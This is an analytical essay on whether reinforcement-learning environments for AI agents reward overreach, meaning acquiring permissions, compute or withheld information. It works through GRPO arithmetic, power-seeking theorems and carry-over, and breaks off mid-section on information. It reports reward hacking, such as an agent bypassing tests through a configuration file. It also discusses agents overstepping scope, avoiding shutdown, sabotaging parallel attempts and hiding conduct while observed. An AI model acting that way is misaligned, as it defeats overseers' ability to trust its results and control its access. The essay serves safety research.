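# Whether agentic training environments reward acquiring permissions, compute and information

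## How agents are trained, and when training rewards an action

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it run commands, edit files or click through a program. Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make the actions in higher-scoring attempts more likely. The tasks come from software engineering, cybersecurity and everyday computer use, and the score usually depends only on the result.

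That last feature worries people who work on AI safety. Many tasks are easier for an agent that has more than the task gave it, such as administrator rights, a second machine, or a file that someone meant to withhold. If attempts that take such things succeed more often, and the score doesn't depend on how they succeeded, training may teach agents to take them. Finding out whether this has happened requires some knowledge of what developers' environments consist of and a stricter definition of "the environment rewards this", a phrase people use loosely.

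### Environments, rollouts and verifiers

An environment consists of a task, the computer system in which an agent attempts it, and the rule that scores the attempt. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the first action to the score. The verifier is the program (occasionally another model) that does the scoring. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, written instructions and any permission checks. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a technical report on training a language model, describes code in which a loop alternates between the model's responses and the environment's until a stopping condition is met. Reward functions then take in the prompt, the answer, the correct answer and the state of the rollout, and return a number. A designer could use this interface to score the steps the agent took, but an outcome reward depends only on where the rollout ended.

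*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon trains agents on coding tasks. The agent receives a written issue, such as a bug report, and a repository (the folder holding a program's source code) in a fixed earlier state. It runs commands and edits files over many turns in a sandbox, an isolated computer meant to limit what it can reach. When it stops, the training software extracts its changes as a patch, applies the patch in a separate sandbox and runs tests. *VerlTool* (2025) defines a typical reward for such a task as 1 if the agent finishes normally and every test passes, and 0 otherwise.

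The separate sandbox keeps the agent from altering the tests, which would let it pass them without fixing anything. That would be reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. Yan and colleagues discard any changes to test-configuration files because an earlier agent had used one to bypass the tests. Developers also hide the tests from the agent, but they then have to check that the hidden tests measure the right thing. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a model listed the requirements that follow from the prompt and the starting code before it looked at the hidden tests, then judged whether the tests enforced them.

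Cybersecurity training often uses a competition format called capture the flag, in which the player has to recover a secret string, the flag, from a vulnerable system. For *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) generated 5,000 such puzzles by encrypting random flags with schemes that have known weaknesses. Their agent, built on the small open model Llama-3.1-8B, could call tools up to four times per puzzle, mostly to run Python code. It earned a reward of 1.0 for an exact match with the flag, and smaller rewards of 0.1 for a correctly formatted answer, 0.2 for a valid tool call and 0.5 for code that ran without error. Over about 250 training steps, the share of rollouts that recovered the flag rose from 10% to 30%. Other cyber environments reward partial progress. *Mastermind* (2026), which trains a model to plan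 how an agent should reproduce known software vulnerabilities, uses graded milestones.

In computer-use tasks, the agent sees screenshots and issues mouse and keyboard actions. Each task in OSWorld, a widely used collection, consists of an instruction, a saved state of a virtual machine, and a script that inspects the machine's final state and returns a reward (*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, 2026). In an example from *SCALECUA* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a trained agent was told to install a particular desktop theme and switch to it. In 47 steps it found the theme on a website, downloaded and unpacked it, and applied it through the terminal, and the script then returned a score of 1. Some environments, such as *OpenComputer* (2026), divide the end state into several checks and reward the agent according to the fraction that pass.

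These scripts make mistakes. Lv and colleagues had experts review 160 rollouts, and the experts agreed with the automatic verdict in 82.5% of cases. The scripts had passed 11 attempts that the experts judged failures and failed 17 that they judged successes. Much real work also has no checkable end state, a limit that *OSReward* (2026) stresses, so existing environments are a skewed sample of what agents later do.

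### What the agent can do and what it may do

A test suite, a string comparison and a check of desktop settings do not measure whether the agent stayed within its scope. The scope is the set of systems, data and actions that the task's author or user has allowed, explicitly or by clear implication. Overreach is an action outside that scope, taken in pursuit of the assigned task.

Scope is easy to confuse with the limits of the sandbox, and the two come apart in both directions. The instructions that Lv and colleagues give their agent include the administrator password of the virtual machine, so an agent that uses administrator rights there is doing nothing it may not do. At Amazon, by contrast, Yan and colleagues found in a live check that all six sandboxes labelled as cut off from the internet could reach it, because the software that should have installed the block had not done so. An agent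 that went online from one of them would have met no barrier and would still have left its scope, assuming it had some way of knowing the rule. (That assumption often fails, and it complicates a good many of the reported cases.)

The type of action also doesn't show whether an agent has overreached. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, compare a task that asks an agent only to read a bug report and suggest a fix with one that asks it to copy information from one online service into another's database. Writing to a file is excessive for the first task but required for the second. They therefore assign each task a sufficient level of access and count only access beyond that level. A rollout that exceeds it is treated as over-privileged even when its final answer is correct and an outcome reward would give it full reward.

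### How this kind of training spread

Reinforcement learning on language models used to consist mostly of training on people's preferences between answers. In February 2024, *DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a less computationally demanding method for mathematics that most of the agent work described above has since adopted. The same year, DigiRL applied reinforcement learning in live environments to Android devices, and WebRL applied it to websites. Lv and colleagues trace the development from these systems to the desktop systems of 2025 and 2026. The cryptography puzzles of Muzsai and colleagues date from June 2025.

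Until then, people had built executable environments by hand, mainly as benchmarks for agents. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey, describes a newer practice of generating them with programs: SWE-smith turns existing code repositories into training tasks, and EnvScaler does something similar for other kinds of tools. Lv and colleagues used language models to write both the tasks and the scripts that score them, at roughly one dollar per accepted task. They produced more than 24,000 tasks, of which nearly 3,000 passed their filters. At Amazon, 122 training runs for coding agents used 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks. At this scale, probably nobody reads every environment to check that an agent can complete the task by permitted means.

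### The group-relative rule

A reward on its own gives the training software little to go on. If every attempt at a task earns 1, then a 1 says nothing about which attempt to imitate. GRPO therefore has the model attempt the same task several times and scores each rollout against the others:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The group mean is the average reward over all the rollouts for that task, and the standard deviation measures how widely those rewards spread around it. The advantage is how far a rollout's reward is above or below the group mean, in standard deviations. Training makes the actions in rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those in rollouts with a negative advantage less likely. The method also limits the size of each change by capping it and by penalising drift from a reference version of the model.

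*DeepSeekMath* applies the same advantage to every token (a fragment of text) in an output. Lv and colleagues do the same with agents, applying one advantage to a whole rollout of up to 50 turns. Training doesn't identify which step led to success, so when an agent fixes a bug, it reinforces the command that fixed it and a look into an unrelated folder ten steps earlier equally.

The division removes the scale of the reward. Suppose that none of eight rollouts recovers the flag in a cryptography puzzle, and one earns the half point for code that runs. Its advantage is exactly the same as if it alone had earned a full point for the flag. Muzsai and colleagues saw something similar. On hard puzzles, where their models almost never recovered the flag, the models came to collect the points for form and stopped pursuing solutions. The researchers attributed this to the rarity of the main reward,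 which fits the arithmetic, and trained on easy puzzles only.

PPO, an older method than GRPO, compares each reward with the reward predicted by a second model trained alongside the first. *Mastermind* still calls such methods a standard backbone of the field. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, keeps GRPO's subtraction but drops its division. All three methods compare a rollout's reward with a baseline, and most of what follows relies only on that comparison.

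### When an environment rewards an action

In the rest of this argument, an environment "rewards" action X if, on the same task, rollouts containing X get a higher expected advantage because of X.

"On the same task" matters because GRPO only compares attempts at one task. If agents use administrator rights mostly on easy tasks, many successful rollouts will include their use, but this alone does not lead training to favour it. "Expected" means on average over many rollouts, since luck may affect the score of any single one. "Because of X" means that the same attempts would have scored lower on average without X, and this is the most demanding condition. The definition applies whether or not anybody intended the effect, and whether or not the verifier can detect X.

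Applied to a given action, it separates four situations that reports of agent behaviour tend to run together.

Acquiring permissions, compute or information may be the goal of the task. In a capture-the-flag task, the verifier checks whether the agent has obtained the secret, so training rewards the agent for obtaining it. Calling this overreach would be a mistake, however alarming the skill may be, because the task designer asked for it.

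X may be a necessary step rather than the goal. The desktop theme was not on the machine, so every successful rollout had to download it. The script checks only the theme, yet training strengthens downloading as surely as if the script had checked for it. Here the download was within scope. If the task's author had forbidden it and supplied no other copy, the task would have been unsolvable, meaning that no permitted route completes it, and training would have strengthened a forbidden action in the same way.

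X may raise the odds of success without being required for it, as running code does on the cryptography puzzles. Muzsai and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model eight tries per puzzle, and it solved 32% of the puzzles at least once without tools and 92% with them. The attempts without tools also had a tighter length limit, so the tools do not account for the whole gap. How strongly an environment rewards a helpful action depends on how well the agent does without it.

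X may also occur in a rollout that succeeded for other reasons. An idle look into an unrelated folder then gets a positive advantage, because every token in the rollout does. Over many rollouts this should cancel out, as agents also look idly into folders in failed attempts. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, for rewards of 0 or 1, the change to the model from one task is proportional to the average over the task's successful rollouts minus the average over its failed ones, so whatever is equally common in both cancels.

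The cancelling can fail, though. If thorough agents both open more folders and fix more bugs, opening folders will be more common among the successes, and training will increase it even though it contributed nothing. On the definition above, the environment still does not reward opening folders. Counting how often agents do X before and after training cannot distinguish an action that is rewarded from one that only accompanies success, and neither can reading a single successful transcript. Distinguishing them requires an intervention, such as running the same task with X blocked or made pointless and comparing the scores. Few published accounts of overreach include one.

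### Eight attempts, one of which oversteps

Suppose an agent attempts a coding task eight times. In seven rollouts it stays within its scope. In the eighth it uses access it had no permission to use, and the tests pass. The verifier checks the patch and gives a reward of 1. The effect of that reward on the agent depends almost entirely on the rewards for the other seven rollouts.

If the other seven rollouts all failed, the mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The overreaching rollout then gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.33, or about +2.65, and each of the others gets about −0.38. If three of the others also succeeded, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and each success gets +1. If all eight succeeded, every reward equals the mean and nothing is reinforced. For k successes among G rollouts, the expressions in Bay and Yearick reduce to an advantage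 of √((G − k)/k) for each success and −√(k/(G − k)) for each failure.

| Successes among the eight, including the overreaching rollout | Advantage of the overreaching rollout | Advantage of each failed rollout | Average advantage of the seven rollouts within scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.25 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −0.14 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | −0.05 |
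| 8 | 0 | none failed | 0 |

The last column helps show whether the agent was rewarded because of the overreach. With four successes, the overreaching rollout gets +1, but so do three rollouts that broke no rule. The permitted route works in about three attempts out of seven, so the agent would probably have earned some of that +1 without overreaching. With one success, only the overreaching rollout succeeded, so nothing in the group suggests another explanation for the credit. The permitted route might still succeed occasionally, and only more attempts would settle that. In general, if overreach always works and the permitted route works with probability q, overreach adds 1 − q to the expected reward, so training reinforces overreach most where the permitted route fails.

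An overreaching rollout is reinforced more when it is the only success in a group of eight than when it is one of four. This is compatible with Bay and Yearick's result that the total change to the model from one task is largest when successes and failures split evenly, with a factor of 0.5, against 0.33 for one success in eight. An even split spreads the positive half of that change over four rollouts, three of which did not overreach, while a lone success receives all of it. GRPO's division by the standard deviation contributes to the difference. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Nathan Lambert's textbook, notes that the division inflates advantages on tasks that nearly all attempts fail or nearly all solve. Without it, the overreaching rollout's advantage would still be larger as the only success (0.875) than as one of four (0.5), but the gap would be smaller.

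Suppose a task can be completed only by overreaching, and after some training half the rollouts do so. Each of those rollouts gets +1, and each one that stays within scope gets −1. When seven of eight overreach, the one that stays within scope gets −2.65, so the rule now discourages restraint as strongly as it first encouraged overreach. Once all eight overreach, the task no longer strengthens or weakens the habit.

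This process starts only if two conditions are met. First, some rollout has to overstep and succeed. If the agent does so in one attempt in a hundred, about one group of eight in thirteen will contain a case. In the other groups every attempt will fail and the agent will learn nothing, as usually happens with an impossible task. Second, the task has to stay in the training set, and common methods for reducing wasted effort can help keep it there. Lv and colleagues drop tasks that the model solves in fewer than about 10% or more than about 90% of first attempts, and they favour those it solves about half the time. Such a filter removes a task that nobody can solve, but it can't distinguish a task that the agent solves once in eight attempts by overstepping from a hard but learnable one. By their weighting formula, that task's sampling weight would roughly triple as the overstepping spread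 to half the rollouts. They report no such case, and in their system a separate agent tries out each new task to see whether its goal is reachable, which should catch many broken ones.

It therefore matters how often the permitted route fails by accident, but the available figures are indirect. Yan and colleagues graded 500 known-good patches under different conditions, and 11 got a different verdict when the tests were denied outbound network traffic, so a correct solution can evidently lose its reward because of a network setting. Those failures arose during grading, where nothing the agent did in its own sandbox would have helped. They show that a permitted route can fail, but not that overreach would be rewarded. Amazon's current check requires that each task's reference patch pass and an empty patch fail, and it rejected two tasks whose tests an empty patch could pass. Because it grades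 stored patches, it cannot detect whether an agent working in the sandbox has everything the task requires. In its 2026 technical report on an incident involving the software-hosting company Hugging Face, OpenAI describes a training task from May 2026 with this problem. The task depended on linked files that the agent had no permitted way to open, though OpenAI had not meant it to be impossible.

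The example assumes a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, regardless of how the agent completes the task. A designer can also subtract a penalty for excess access, as Tu and Tu do, which changes the calculation. The example also assumes that the overreach worked. If another attempt at the task succeeds, an attempt that oversteps and fails gets the same negative advantage as any other failure. By this calculation, an environment whose barriers hold will then train agents not to test them.

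## The general argument that training rewards gaining access and resources

The example of the eight attempts depended on a flaw in one task, but an older argument doesn't depend on any particular flaw. It holds that more access and resources help with almost any task, so an agent that trains on enough different tasks should learn to acquire them. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, a company that trains such agents, describes this argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) before disagreeing with it. In his version, agents train in many environments on goals such as writing an app or designing a drug. They find that gaining power helps with all of these goals, "generalize the lesson", and then treat the real world as one more task.

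The argument has four premises:

1. Permissions, compute and information help with most tasks.
2. Agents try to gain them during training, at least occasionally.
3. When such an attempt succeeds, training reinforces it.
4. What the agent learns this way carries over to new settings.

If all four claims hold, training produces agents that gather more access than their tasks need, even though nobody asked for this. Mathematics can help assess the claim about tasks. The other three claims, about what agents try, what training reinforces and what carries over, are mostly empirical, and proofs can only show what to look for when testing them.

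### Whether access and resources help with most tasks

Philosophers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that some means are useful for nearly every goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists gaining resources, gaining information and keeping options open among the usual examples. It suggests that many if not all of the usual examples are forms of seeking power, defined as the ability to achieve many different goals. Administrator rights, a second machine and a withheld file can all add to an agent's power in this sense.

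*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned the idea into theorems. It models an environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, actions that move the agent between states with fixed probabilities, and a reward for each state. A policy picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Near 0, only the next state's reward matters, and near 1, rewards in the distant future count almost fully. Turner and colleagues study what optimal policies do under most of the reward functions an environment could have, rather than fixing one.

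In a toy example of the counting argument, an agent at a fork can go left to a single end state or right to a junction from which it can reach any of three others. The agent's reward depends only on where it ends up, and the reward for each end state is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right is best three times in four.

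The argument doesn't depend on random draws. Any four different rewards, say 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways, of which 6 put the 4 on the left and 18 put it on the right. Turner and colleagues prove a more general result. If the options on one side contain a copy of the options on the other, then for every reward function that favours the smaller side, swapping rewards between states gives one that favours the larger. So at least half of the arrangements that favour one side over the other favour the larger side.

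They also define a measure of power, written POWER, for an agent in state s:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average, over reward functions, of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s. R(s) is the reward for starting in s, which the definition subtracts because the agent has no control over it. The factor in front keeps the measure finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the end state on the left has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. The junction on the right has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

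Going right at the fork therefore gains power and is usually optimal, but the action that gains more power is not always more likely to be optimal. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), contains a small environment in which one action has more POWER than another, 3/4 against 2/3, yet is optimal only a third of the time. Seeking power is a detour in that environment, and it can be one for agents on computers too. An agent with a limit of 50 turns that spends ten of them gaining rights it turns out not to need has 40 left for the task. The tendency for power-gaining actions to be optimal also depends on how much weight future rewards get. At γ = 0 only the next state counts, and if every state's reward comes from the same distribution, left and right are equally likely to be better.

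The theorems assume that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and acts optimally. Neither is true of real agents, though Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold anyway. A more important limitation here is that their claim about "most" reward functions counts every arrangement of rewards equally, and they grant that designers do not choose arrangements at random. They add that it may be hard to specify a reward that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

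Developers choose the end state of a training task rather than drawing it at random, and they usually check, as Amazon does, that a correct solution exists. If the fork represented such a task set, the reward would be on the left nearly every time, and the three end states on the right would earn no reward. An agent with administrator rights can put a machine into more states than one without them, but the verifier checks for a state the designer meant the agent to reach without extra rights. Overreach therefore adds almost nothing to the expected reward on an easy, working task.

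This narrows the premise but doesn't refute it. On a hard task, the permitted route often fails even when nothing is broken. Obtaining a withheld answer would raise the score on almost any such task. Extra compute would help with some of them, and extra permissions probably with fewer, since administrator access rarely helps a programmer find a bug they're stuck on. The premise therefore looks strongest for information, and grouping the three kinds of gain together as "power" is misleading.

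The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that the leading power-seeking theorems face five challenges. In a later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that no leading defence of instrumental convergence establishes a version strong enough to support the conclusion that AI will disempower humanity. The claim that training rewards overreach requires much less, only that extra access raises the score on some tasks that stay in the training set. A theorem about most reward functions is neither necessary nor sufficient to show this.

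### Whether agents try it during training

A trained agent learns only from what it has done, so it may never discover the best action, which an optimal policy takes by definition. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption of optimality, which brings their analysis closer to the case of trained agents.

The argument treats a training procedure as something that takes in a reward function and produces behaviour. At the fork, the procedure is retargetable from left to right if a swap of rewards turns every arrangement of rewards that sends the agent left into one that sends it right. If n different swaps do this and never produce the same arrangement twice, at least n times as many arrangements send the agent right as left. At the fork, n is 3. The result covers procedures that pick the best end state and procedures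 that pick one at random, but not a procedure that goes left whatever the rewards are.

Whether a real algorithm is retargetable depends on how well it explores. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an old video game in which the player collects keys, swords and other items from a series of rooms. DQN, an early deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, never gets out of the first room, so rewards for items elsewhere can't affect what it learns. Suppose another algorithm can explore three more rooms, one of which holds a sword, and is rewarded for each item it has at the end. If it stays in the first room because the key there earns a larger reward than the sword, swapping the two rewards will make it leave to get the sword. Better algorithms are more retargetable in this sense, and Turner and Tadepalli expect them to have a stronger tendency to seek power. They label the step from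 games to advanced agents in the real world as speculation.

Coding agents can explore more effectively than DQN could. They start from a language model trained on a great deal of text about how computers work, so they don't have to discover a way to gain access through random actions. They also don't have to try often, because training can reinforce even a rare success. The premise that agents sometimes try to gain access is therefore plausible for capable agents, though how often they try depends on the model and environment.

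Attempts at power-seeking are hard to count. In *Power-Seeking Agents Will Likely Be Developed* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Alec Harris suggests that early power-seeking might look like an agent beginning a task by logging in to a server it needs. Much legitimate work begins the same way, so a count of logins would not measure overreach.

The theory implies that whether rewards favour keeping options open depends on what they attach to. In the opening position of Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five possible moves, one of which is down. If the rewards attach to moves, most arrangements of rewards favour one of the other four. But if every move except down kills the player, and the rewards attach to the situation some time later, most arrangements favour down, because a living player can get to more places. Outcome rewards in agent training attach to where the agent ends up,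 so most arrangements of them favour keeping options open. Turner and Tadepalli consider a procedure less worrying, but also less useful in practice, if it can be steered only between individual actions.

### What training reinforces when an attempt works

Even if training reinforces an agent's successful attempt to overstep its limits, we can't conclude from this what the agent has learned. It might now want reward, access, or neither.

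In a 2022 essay, "Reward is not the optimization target", Turner argued against assuming that a trained network wants reward. As Turner and Tadepalli summarise it in a footnote, reward supplies the updates that change the network, and so shapes how it behaves in new situations, but nothing guarantees that the network will pursue reward outside its training tasks. On this view, reward strengthens whatever computations produced the rewarded action. Quintin Pope and Turner developed the idea into shard theory, which holds that a learner's values consist of many such computations, or shards, each of which becomes active in situations like those in which reward strengthened it.

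The group-relative rule fits this description well. It makes the words and commands of a successful rollout more likely given the text that came before them. In the example of the eight attempts, that text might include a failed tool call, an error message and the agent's remark that it can't continue. The overreach comes right after this text, so training directly strengthens overreach in that context.

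The narrowest thing the agent could learn from this is a habit of looking for access elsewhere when the supplied tools fail, and the broadest is an aim of gaining access whenever some is available. Either would have produced the rollout that training reinforced, so that rollout doesn't show which one the agent learned. Training on tasks with working tools might separate the two, but outcome rewards do little to help. If the permitted route works, an attempt that picks up unnecessary access earns the same reward of 1, and gets the same advantage, as one that doesn't. The score therefore doesn't encourage the broad aim, and discourages it only through the turns it wastes and any damage it does to the task.

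### Resets and short episodes

Power accumulates outside training. Money, for example, is useful for so many ends largely because what is earned this year buys options next year. But most gains made during training disappear, because every attempt at a task starts from the same saved state. The group-relative rule more or less requires this. If the fifth attempt inherited what the fourth had installed, the eight attempts would no longer be at the same task, and comparing their scores would mean little.

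Because environments reset after each episode, training can reward acquisition only if it helps the agent before the verifier runs. For example, permissions gained at turn 10 that help at turn 30 still raise the score. This gives the agent a reason to acquire what it can use soon, but not to stockpile.

Episode length matters for the same reason. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) makes this point about AIs with far larger ambitions. An AI that is scored once it has built a single training environment has little time to take control of anything first, while one that treats its whole deployment as a single episode has much more. Harris accepts that short tasks weaken the incentive, because an action's later effects matter less relative to the action itself. He still expects developers to lengthen tasks, since agents that can carry out long projects are more valuable. Turner, on his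 website turntrout, also considers longer-term goals reasonably likely in systems trained to act autonomously.

One reply to the objection is that a reset may not cover everything a sandbox can reach. If many sandboxes can write to the same outside service, what one attempt leaves there may still be available to the next. This has happened at OpenAI, where agents exchanged messages on a shared board, a case that belongs with the evidence on information.

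Persistence doesn't by itself create an incentive to accumulate, however, because the credit may go to a different attempt. Suppose one of eight attempts succeeds by overreaching and leaves something on a shared service that lets a second attempt succeed too. The second attempt's advantage rises from −0.38 to +1.73. The first attempt's falls from +2.65 to +1.73, because it is no longer the only success. By the definition used here, the environment rewards taking what others have left and slightly discourages leaving it. Redwood Research mentions the extreme version, in which a rollout gains under GRPO by sabotaging other attempts at the same task. If the second attempt belongs to a different task, the first attempt's advantage doesn't change.

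Training would reward an agent for leaving things behind only if several attempts shared a reward, as can happen when a team of agents is trained on a joint result. Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, and notes that work from many transcripts might determine a single reward. Where agents share a score, shared services do most to weaken the objection that environments reset. Elsewhere, they mainly give agents a reason to search for what other attempts left behind.

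### What carries over to new settings

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), both at DeepMind, give the most formal treatment of carry-over in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that training leaves an agent with a goal, which may differ from the reward it trained on. Their term "training-compatible goal set" refers to all the goals under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, the training levels always have a coin at the far end. Getting the coin and reaching the end of the level are therefore both training-compatible goals, and agents trained this way have run past the coin when researchers moved it.

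Suppose the agent is in an unfamiliar state, where one action shuts it down and the others lead to states it can revisit repeatedly. Training did not include these states, so a compatible goal can assign them any values. If shutdown is best under one compatible goal, swapping the value of shutdown with that of a state the agent can revisit gives another compatible goal, under which the agent avoids shutdown to collect the higher value repeatedly. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead it to avoid shutdown. For n = 3, that is three in four, as at the fork.

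Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal and that training picks this goal at random from the goals compatible with training. They also assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that rewards are never negative, and that the agent gives the future a high weight. Finally, the new state the agent faces must be so unlike training that it can't reach any training state from there. The assumption of random choice leaves out everything the model learned before reinforcement learning. The assumption about the new state also fits coding agents poorly, because after training they use similar tools on similar repositories.

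Their proof never uses the premises about attempts and reinforcement, so it would also apply to an agent that had never gained extra access in training. Evidence about whether environments reward overreach therefore neither supports the result nor counts against it. The argument from training needs a more specific kind of carry-over, in which a tendency strengthened by reward extends beyond the tasks where it was rewarded.

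How far the tendency extends depends on what it is, and it could be something other than a narrow habit or a broad aim of gaining access. Redwood Research calls AIs "fitness-seekers" if they pursue whatever leads training to select them, or something close to it. One kind aims for a high reward on the current episode. Another aims to be the model that the developer deploys, even if that means getting less reward. Both would take access when it helped them achieve their aim, but neither values it for its own sake. The table shows what each tendency should lead to in three situations. The entries are inferences from the definitions, and nobody has measured them.

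| What the agent has learned | Permitted tools work | Permitted tools fail | Extra access is available but can't affect the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A habit tied to broken tools | Stays within scope | Looks for access elsewhere | Ignores it |
| A general aim of gaining access | Takes extra access | Takes extra access | Takes it |
| An aim of scoring well on the episode | Oversteps only if that would raise the score | Oversteps if it expects the result to pass | Ignores it |
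| An aim of being deployed | Behaves as it expects developers to want | Oversteps only if it expects this to help its selection | Ignores it, at least while it might be noticed |

Every row is consistent with overreach when tools fail, so a transcript of an agent overstepping in a broken environment, which is what many incident reports contain, is little evidence of which row applies. The last column separates the general aim from the rest. Redwood Research proposes identifying the reward-seeker through what it calls honest tests, in which developers truthfully offer an AI control over its own training in an isolated setting and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A habit tied to broken tools would give the AI no reason to do this. The test depends on the AI believing the offer, and Redwood Research admits that the AI may not believe it.

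Redwood Research argues that training may produce broad aims because a pattern that applies everywhere gets reinforced in more circumstances than one that applies only when a tool breaks. But it says that fitness-seekers are far from certain to emerge, and it does not count rote habits of reward hacking as fitness-seeking. It suspects that these habits are less dangerous because they involve less ambition and depend on familiar circumstances. A follow-up, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, adds that more ambitious motives may replace fitness-seeking during deployment, and that one instance of a model may pass these motives on to others.

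Amodei's main objection to the general argument also concerns carry-over. He writes that the argument assumes a model pursues one narrow goal and works out everything else as a means to it. Anthropic's researchers have found that models take on a wide range of humanlike characters from the text they first learn from, and that later training mostly selects among these characters. Later training can also show a model how to carry out a task, so the model doesn't have to derive its methods from the goal. Amodei still thinks power-seeking could occur, because a model could simply have a power-hungry character, perhaps one it picked up from fiction. He has seen more of this kind of training than most critics have, but he also has a commercial interest in how people judge it.

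Harris agrees with Amodei about current models but disagrees about where they are heading. In the first stage of training, a model learns to continue text and gets no credit for how one word affects the predictability of later words, so it has no incentive to gather resources, although it may imitate people who do. Reinforcement learning does give credit for later effects. Harris thinks the first stage provides a buffer against resource-seeking because it seems to shape the model more strongly, because it comes first, and because a decent character rarely stops a model from solving a maths problem. He expects this buffer to weaken as developers devote a larger share of compute to reinforcement learning, set longer tasks, and choose tasks that require more general problem-solving.

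Harris offers no measurements, and studies of carry-over are only beginning to provide them. If he is right, overreach should become more common as training tasks get longer and more varied, even if every permitted route works. If the narrow-habit view is right, and agents are mostly learning a habit from broken tools, overreach should instead increase with the number of broken tasks in the training set.

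## Information: searching for context and taking what was withheld

Of the three kinds of gain, information is the one that most plausibly helps with almost any task. Suppose a bug has two possible fixes, and from what an agent has seen so far, each is equally likely to be right. If the agent picks one at random, it succeeds half the time, but if it first reads a log file in another folder that identifies the right fix, it succeeds every time. Reading the log therefore earns more reward on average, even though the verifier only runs the tests.

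Suppose the agent attempts this task eight times, reading the log in four attempts and guessing in the other four. About six attempts will succeed. Under the group-relative rule, each success then gets an advantage of +0.58 and each failure −1.73, so the attempts that read the log average +0.58 and the guesses average −0.58. Reading the log meets the strict definition of a rewarded action because it caused this difference.

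### Why free information never lowers the expected result

I. J. Good proved a general version of this in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and finds forerunners in Leonard Savage's work of 1954, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. The agent in Good's proof has to choose one of several acts and can first make an observation with several possible results. Let f(j, k) be the probability of result k multiplied by the expected reward of act j once the agent has seen k. Then:

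expected reward without looking = max over j of [sum over k of f(j, k)]

expected reward with looking = sum over k of [max over j of f(j, k)]

An agent that looks before acting can choose a different act for each possible result, or the same act every time if that is best, while an agent that doesn't look must choose one act for all of them. Looking therefore never lowers the expected reward. In the log example, either fix earns 0.5 without looking, while looking earns 1, because each of the two things the log might show contributes 0.5.

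The gain is zero if no result would change the agent's choice. Suppose the first fix is right 90% of the time and the log identifies the right one only 80% of the time. Even when the log points to the second fix, the first is still more likely to be right (0.18 against 0.08), so a sensible agent ignores the log and succeeds 90% of the time. An agent that always follows the log succeeds only 80% of the time. Good's result applies to agents that weigh evidence correctly, which language models don't always do.

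The rule also covers only information that an agent can get without giving anything up. In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Wheeler describes the received view, which he calls lore, that apparent exceptions to the rule all involve a hidden downside to learning. For an agent with limited turns, the downside is obvious, because opening files uses up turns and adds text that the agent has to keep track of.

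These drawbacks are often small compared with what a search might find. If there is a one in ten chance that a folder contains the log, opening it adds five percentage points to the expected success rate. Training can therefore reward a habit of searching widely when unsure, even though most searches find nothing. Idly opening an unrelated folder, by contrast, never helps, so its effect on training cancels out over many attempts.

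Good's theorem also applies to information the agent is forbidden to see. Designers tend to withhold the material that would settle the task, such as the tests or a finished solution, so forbidden information is often worth more to the agent than anything it is allowed to read. Good's reasoning also suggests when an agent should accept some risk to get it. If the permitted route succeeds in 10% of attempts, and trying to get a hidden answer succeeds in 30% and causes the rest to fail, then trying to get the answer triples the expected reward.

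### Whether gathering information is power-seeking

Training that rewards agents for finding things out may also reward a mild form of power-seeking. That depends on whether information is a small amount of power or something else.

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* gives the best formal case for a difference of degree. Tarsney represents an agent's situation by the set of lotteries the agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. One situation gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and more. An agent that has not read the log can produce any chance of success from zero, by submitting nothing, up to 50%. Reading the log extends the range to 100%. An agent with free information can always act as if it didn't have it, so the information never removes a lottery, and it increases the agent's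 power whenever it adds one.

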